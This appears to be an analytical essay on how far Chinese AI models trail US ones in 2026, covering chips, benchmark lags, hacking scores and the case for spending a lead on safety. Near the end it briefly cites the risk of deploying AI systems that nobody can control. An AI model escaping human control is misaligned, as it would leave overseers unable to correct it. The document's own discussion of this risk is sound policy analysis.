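DeepSeek had gone further than most in using Chinese chips. When it released V4 in April, Huawei announced that large clusters of its Ascend 950 chips would support the model. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted in Liu's *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (2026), thought V4 could have a bigger effect than R1 because V4 runs on Huawei and Cambricon chips, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's. But this compares running one model with training another, and running a model is easier.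 Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had to postpone a model that year after it failed to train it on Huawei's chips.

Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200.

| Specification | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic when running models | 2 petaFLOP/s | 50 petaFLOP/s | 25 times |
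| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s | About 5 times |
| Connection to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s | 1.3 times |

These figures put Huawei closer to Nvidia for serving users than for pretraining. A model's writing speed depends mainly on how quickly the chip reads its memory, which Nvidia's chips do about five times as fast. Pretraining depends much more on how quickly the chip does arithmetic. Reinforcement learning needs both, since it combines writing and training.

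A company could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it could get enough. SBS reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, remains a bottleneck because US controls keep it from buying the best production equipment. DeepSeek also has to move its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN.

Efficiency gains can reduce the number of chips a company needs. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets the model match ones with two to three trillion. If so, Z.ai could offer some of the ability it wanted from GLM-5.5 with about a quarter of the parameters. However, CAISI had found Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2's coding too generous. US companies with far more chips can also adopt the design if Z.ai publishes it.

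## What the delay implies for the lead of US developers

A published lag is usually the age of the US model that the best Chinese model has matched. A US developer with a new model instead needs to know how long a Chinese developer will take to match it. In 2026 that time was longer than most published lags. The evidence suggests about seven to 11 months for general ability, counted from the US model's announcement. For hacking, nearly eight months had passed by early December without a public match.

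### Looking back and looking ahead

The two numbers can differ even on a single index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the backward-looking lag was about three months.

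EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) misread the 93-day lag as the time Moonshot needed to catch up. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro 53 days after Fable 5.1 came out and published the weights after 64 days. The lag reached 93 days because no stronger open model appeared in the following month.

The forward-looking gap starts from the best US model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's figures, the best US score was between 323 and 337 on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, so the US frontier gained 31 to 45 points in the next 177 days. At the same pace, a Chinese developer would need four to six months from 3 December to gain 31 points.

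The forward-looking gap is longer here because US models improved quickly in the autumn. If both countries progressed at the same steady pace, the two numbers would be equal.

The difference was larger on the ECI in July. According to scaling01's trend lines, Kimi K3 was 6.1 months behind, but a Chinese model would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Mythos was announced.

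### Whether a Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful test of the forward-looking gap because it was a large advance, especially in hacking, and Chinese developers had almost eight months, from 7 April to early December, to match it.

Mythos Preview's general ability is hard to compare with that of other models because Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations and published a score only on its own version of the ECI. scaling01 converted this score to about 161 on the ordinary ECI, with a 90% confidence interval of 158 to 166. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, scored 160, and scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If the two are about equally capable, Fable 5 can stand in for Mythos Preview in comparisons of general ability.

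K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If that counts as a match, Moonshot took 200 days (6.6 months) from the announcement of Mythos Preview to its own announcement on 24 October. Moonshot's earlier pace makes this plausible. Its ECI score had been rising by 13.8 points a year, and K3 scored about 155.5 in July, so a model on the same trend would have reached about 159 by late October. That is just inside the range for Mythos Preview, but it is an extrapolation, not a test result for K3.1 Pro.

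By contrast, in the Arena ranking, which is based on users' votes, no Chinese model had yet matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than nine months old. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November, published by the Chinese technology site ITHome, Fable 5 had 1,504 points and Opus 4.6 had 1,503. The best Chinese model was the older Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488, while K3.1 Pro had 1,482. However, Arena measures which answers people prefer, and K3.1 Pro's developers put most of their effort into agent work.

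K3.1 Pro therefore probably came close to Mythos Preview in general ability, but there is no good evidence that it matched it. The forecasts also put a match around the end of 2026 or a little later. scaling01's trend for Moonshot alone reaches Mythos Preview's score on 23 December, and its trend for Z.ai on 31 December. In April, forecasters at Sentinel expected an open model to reach Mythos's level on 15 December on average, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach an ECI of 160 by March 2027.

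| Comparison with Mythos Preview | Date of the match | Time since 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, if K3.1 Pro counts as a match | 24 October 2026 | 6.6 months |
| General ability, if it does not | None by 4 December 2026 | More than 7.9 months |
| ECI forecast from Moonshot's trend | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months |
| ECI forecast from Z.ai's trend | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months |
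| ECI forecast from the overall Chinese trend | 7 March 2027 | 11 months |
| Hacking, in public tests | None by 4 December 2026 | More than 7.9 months |

Hacking gives a clearer answer. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview had scored 57%, while K3 reached only 32% in the July test by UK AISI and CAISI. (The two scores come from separate studies and are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.)

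K3.1 Pro might have come closer if Moonshot had not deliberately made it worse at hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking data from the training text and from its reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Outsiders have not verified either score, and neither can be compared with ExploitBench scores.

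The lower bound of nearly eight months therefore applies to public models. Moonshot may have had a stronger hacking model internally. If other Chinese companies also start removing hacking skills before release, tests of their public models will become less and less reliable as a measure of what those companies can do.

CAISI and AISI had found a backward-looking lag of only about four months on hacking tasks in June. The size of Anthropic's advance explains much of the difference. According to the newsletter TheWhiteBox, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, mainly because it was good at writing working attacks. The evidence that it was unusually good at finding new flaws was weaker. A Chinese developer that stays four months behind the trend would need about 11 months (4 + 7) to match Mythos Preview, which again gives March 2027.

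### The months before release

Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Moonshot's possible match came eight months after that February date. Counting from the same date, the public lead in hacking had lasted 9.3 months by 4 December.

The Chinese developer also has its model for some time before announcing it. If *F* is the forward-looking gap between announcements, and *h* is the time each developer has its model before announcing it, the time between the two finished models is

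$$F + h_{\text{US}} - h_{\text{China}}$$

If Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for two weeks before announcing it, the lead would be 200 + 42 − 14 = 228 days, or 7.5 months. scaling01 thinks US developers test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese developers do, so the true lead could be about a month longer.

OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for about seven months. If US companies again kept their best models private for that long, the lag between publicly released US and Chinese models could shrink while the real US lead grew, because outsiders would be comparing Chinese models with old US ones.

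### Adding up the steps

The Mythos case gives the length of one lead. To see what might happen in other cases, it helps to split the time into the steps that a Chinese developer has to complete:

$$T = h + d + w + m + r$$

Here *h* is the time the US developer keeps the model private, *d* is the time the Chinese developer needs to work out the method, *w* is the wait for enough chips or for the next planned training run, *m* is the training time, and *r* is the time for testing and release. The table shows two scenarios. The numbers are assumptions, chosen to be close to cases with known dates where such cases exist.

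| Step | Short scenario | Long scenario |
|---|---|---|
| US developer keeps the model private (*h*) | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Working out the method (*d*) | 0.5 months | 3 months |
| Waiting for chips or the next run (*w*) | None | 6 months |
| Training (*m*) | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Testing and release (*r*) | 0.5 months | 1 month |
| **Total lead time** | **5 months** | **17 months** |
| Counted from the US announcement | 3.5 months | 14 months |

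The short scenario describes a post-training method that works on a base model the Chinese developer already has, as reasoning training did in 2024. Moonshot's latest release suggests how long the training and release might take. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company kept K3's base and added much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3, close to the three months that the scenario allows for training, testing and release. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, which is also close to the scenario's 3.5 months.

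The long scenario describes a method that needs a new base model, at a time when chips are hard to rent. It uses Epoch AI's assumption of three months for a training run, plus a month of post-training. The six-month wait is the average for a company that starts a major run only once a year, roughly the pace Moonshot expects if it loses all its overseas chips.

The wait for chips makes up half of the 12-month difference between the totals, so a faster spread of ideas would not shorten the long scenario much. Even if the Chinese developer understood the method on the day it was announced, the total would fall only from 17 months to 14.

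The sum can be too high because the steps may overlap. A Chinese developer already working on the same idea can have its data and chips ready before the US announcement. The sum can also be too low, because it only covers the time until a Chinese developer finishes a model that uses the method, and that model may still be weaker than the US one. A developer with a tenth of the compute might need a second, larger run or further efficiency gains to match the original.

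### What the lead means in ability

The value of a lead depends on how much models improve in that time. scaling01 notes that the time horizon of AI models in software engineering has been doubling about every four months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. At this rate, a lead of *L* months means that US models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

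$$2^{L/4}$$

If time horizons double every four months, a seven-month lead corresponds to a time horizon about 3.4 times as long (2^1.75). The table also shows what this would mean if the best US model had a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. The last column uses a rate of 14 ECI points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

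| Lead | Factor in task length | Chinese time horizon if the US one is 40 hours | Difference in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.4 | 17 hours | 6 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 12 hours | 8 |
| 11 months | 6.7 | 6 hours | 13 |
| 17 months | 19 | 2 hours | 20 |

These factors are sensitive to the doubling time. If time horizons doubled every seven months, a seven-month lead would mean a horizon twice as long. A horizon 3.4 times as long does not make a model 3.4 times as useful. Either model may be good enough for a company that only needs help with one-hour tasks, but a project that requires the model to work alone for a week could be possible only with the longer-horizon model.

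A lag of the same length also means a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A seven-month lag was a difference of four or five points before then, compared with about eight now. Chinese developers have therefore had to speed up by almost as much as US ones just to keep the lag from growing.

### Why catching up takes less compute

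Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for improvements that let a developer get the same result with less compute. Suppose a follower's only savings came from this progress, which Epoch AI researchers estimated halves the required compute every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then match a given model after

$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

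Chinese developers have been much faster than ordinary algorithmic progress would predict. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1-preview by 130 days and used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute. Ordinary algorithmic progress over that time would cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.4. DeepSeek must have achieved the remaining sevenfold reduction in some other way, unless the guess for o1's compute is far too high.

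DeepSeek's efficient base model partly explains how quickly it followed US developers. Followers also know the goal is achievable, and they can train on the stronger model's answers and focus on the tests that customers and journalists look at. Epoch AI expects the savings from distillation to be much larger for a developer that cares only about a few narrow skills.

Catch-up progress, which means reproducing an existing level of ability, is therefore faster than progress at the frontier. Once a developer has caught up, it has no better model to imitate and no proof that the next step will work, so extrapolating the catch-up rate does not show that China will overtake the United States.

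scaling01's projections illustrate the risk. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Chinese models had improved faster than US ones since about August to October 2025. If those trends continued, Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group would pass US ones late that year. On the ECI, whose tests cover a broader range of subjects, the trend lines never cross. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading, that the index tests skills which are easy to train for, and that distillation may have helped. Choosing the two fastest-improving Chinese companies could also exaggerate the trend.

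By late November, Fable 5.2's 18-point lead on that index had made the first projection look doubtful, though part of the lead may have come from new tests.

### What could lengthen the lead

Epoch AI points out that if AI speeds up AI research, the gap in ability could widen even while the gap in compute stays the same. If AI assistance makes US developers progress 20% faster while Chinese developers continue at the old pace, the forward-looking gap grows by 0.2 months every month, or 2.4 months a year. It would grow more slowly if Chinese researchers got similar help from their own models several months later.

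US companies could also sell their best models to fewer customers, as Anthropic already does to some extent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply. A Chinese developer can therefore still learn from the model's answers to ordinary requests, though not from its most sensitive skills.

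Keeping only the method secret probably adds little to a developer's lead, because rivals learn from the product's release that the approach works. In the short scenario, working out the method takes two weeks of a five-month total. Secrecy would matter more if the company kept the product private too, but it would then lose the sales income that helps pay for its next model.

Chip controls have the largest effect in the long scenario, but they take time to work because companies can keep using the chips they already have and finish models that are already far along in development.

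### What could shorten the lead

Stealing a finished model's weights would shorten the lead more than anything else on this list. A thief could skip three of the five steps, since they would not have to work out the method, find chips for training or run the training. They would still need enough chips to run the model for many users.

Better Chinese chips would shorten the wait for compute, though Epoch AI expects little help from them in the next two to three years.

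US companies could also give away part of their lead by publishing strong open-weight models. Current US open-weight models would do little to help Chinese developers. Raschka found that the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's researchers, electricity and data will not change the frontier much in the near future, although some observers expect China to gain from them. She points out that researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a lack of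 chips.

Qian argues that companies in both countries pretrain on much the same web pages, of which only about 1.1% are in Chinese. In her view, the larger gains now come from post-training, which needs specialised data that Chinese companies still often buy. She cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

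If that is right, the change has opposite effects on the lead. More of the new methods will resemble the short scenario, since a developer can apply them without building a new base model. But post-training on this scale now takes a lot of compute. A follower that tried to copy a 2026 model with as little compute as DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning would probably fall short of it.

### Whether to spend the lead on safety

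Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that a lead over China gives democratic countries room to slow down. He warned, in a passage quoted by Qian, that if US companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible".

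The forward-looking gap is the right measure for this argument. If US developers stopped improving their models today, it is the time until a Chinese model would catch up. A partial slowdown lasts longer. If the gap is *F* months and US developers continue at a fraction *s* of their normal speed while Chinese developers keep up the full pace, the lead lasts

$$\frac{F}{1-s} \text{ months}$$

If US developers have a six-month lead and stop completely, Chinese developers working at their usual pace would catch up in six months. Catching up would take 12 months if US developers slowed to half speed, and five years if they slowed by 10%. The lead could last somewhat longer during a complete stop if Chinese progress depends partly on new US models. If Chinese developers fell to 80% of their usual pace without those models to learn from, they would need seven and a half months to catch up.

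These numbers apply to a slowdown in research. More testing before a release need not use up any of the lead if research continues in the meantime. The company loses sales, but the delay also postpones when rivals can start learning from the model. The objection that a lead of a few months is too short for safety work is therefore much stronger against a long pause in training than against, say, six more weeks of testing.

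A single US company has less room to slow down than the country as a whole. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year and that no other model had led for much more than three months. Every model at the frontier of the ECI has come from the United States, so the companies that overtook the leaders were American too. Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, makes pausing depend on having a significant lead. If that includes a lead over US rivals, Anthropic will seldom have one that lasts long enough, even while China is most of a year behind. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem only if the US companies slow down together.

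Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. She put the question to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before any slowdown. None had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that more was always better. She thinks fear of losing a race shapes this view more than measurements do. China has consistently been well behind on the ECI, yet people cite talent, electricity or the use of open models as reasons to think it is winning. If the required lead has no upper limit, people can keep arguing against regulation indefinitely on the grounds that the US must get ahead first.

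Someone who favours a larger lead could reply that the right size is uncertain because measurements of the gap are uncertain. A government that believed the three-month lag on the Progress Index would allow much less time for a slowdown than one that believed the 11-month forecast for Mythos Preview. This uncertainty is a reason for a safety margin, but the size of the margin still has to be specified. A policy could do this in advance, for example by permitting a slowdown while the estimated forward-looking gap stays above six months and ending it when the gap falls below three.

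In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He says this makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation, and the lead makes the country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a temporary advantage.

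Like Stanford HAI's 2.7%, his figure is a percentage of a score, so it is weak evidence of how many months ahead US developers are. The general point still holds, though, since none of the evidence from 2026 suggests that a US developer can count on being years ahead. If dropping a safety rule sped up US research by 10%, it would add only about 1.2 months to the lead each year.

Abiri's second assumption is harder to judge for AI. He argues that clear rules can encourage investment and reduce uncertainty, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. A rule that required months of testing before each training run would slow a developer down, even if it made investors more confident.

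The third matters most for the argument over racing. In Abiri's view, a country that drops its safeguards faces more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term and easier access to biological weapons later. In the long term, it risks deploying systems that nobody can control. A lead gained this way would create the dangers it was supposed to give people time to prevent. Supporters of a lead can answer that a Chinese developer in front might take the same risks, so US restraint alone would not remove them.

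Amodei and Abiri both start from a lead of months. Amodei concludes that the United States can slow down only a little, while Abiri concludes that it gains only a little by hurrying. Both can be right, but they disagree in practice about how valuable a few months would be. If AI systems greatly sped up AI research, the company that was then seven months ahead might gain far more than a factor of 3.4 in task length, and it would have the strongest incentive not to use the time for safety.

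How the US keeps its lead affects how much time its developers have for safety work. Faster US research leaves less time to test each generation of models. Chip controls and defences against distillation slow Chinese developers instead, so US developers can keep the same lead without hurrying. But these measures also push Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and may make an agreement between the two governments harder to reach. The time they provide improves safety only if US companies use it for safety work rather than to race each other.
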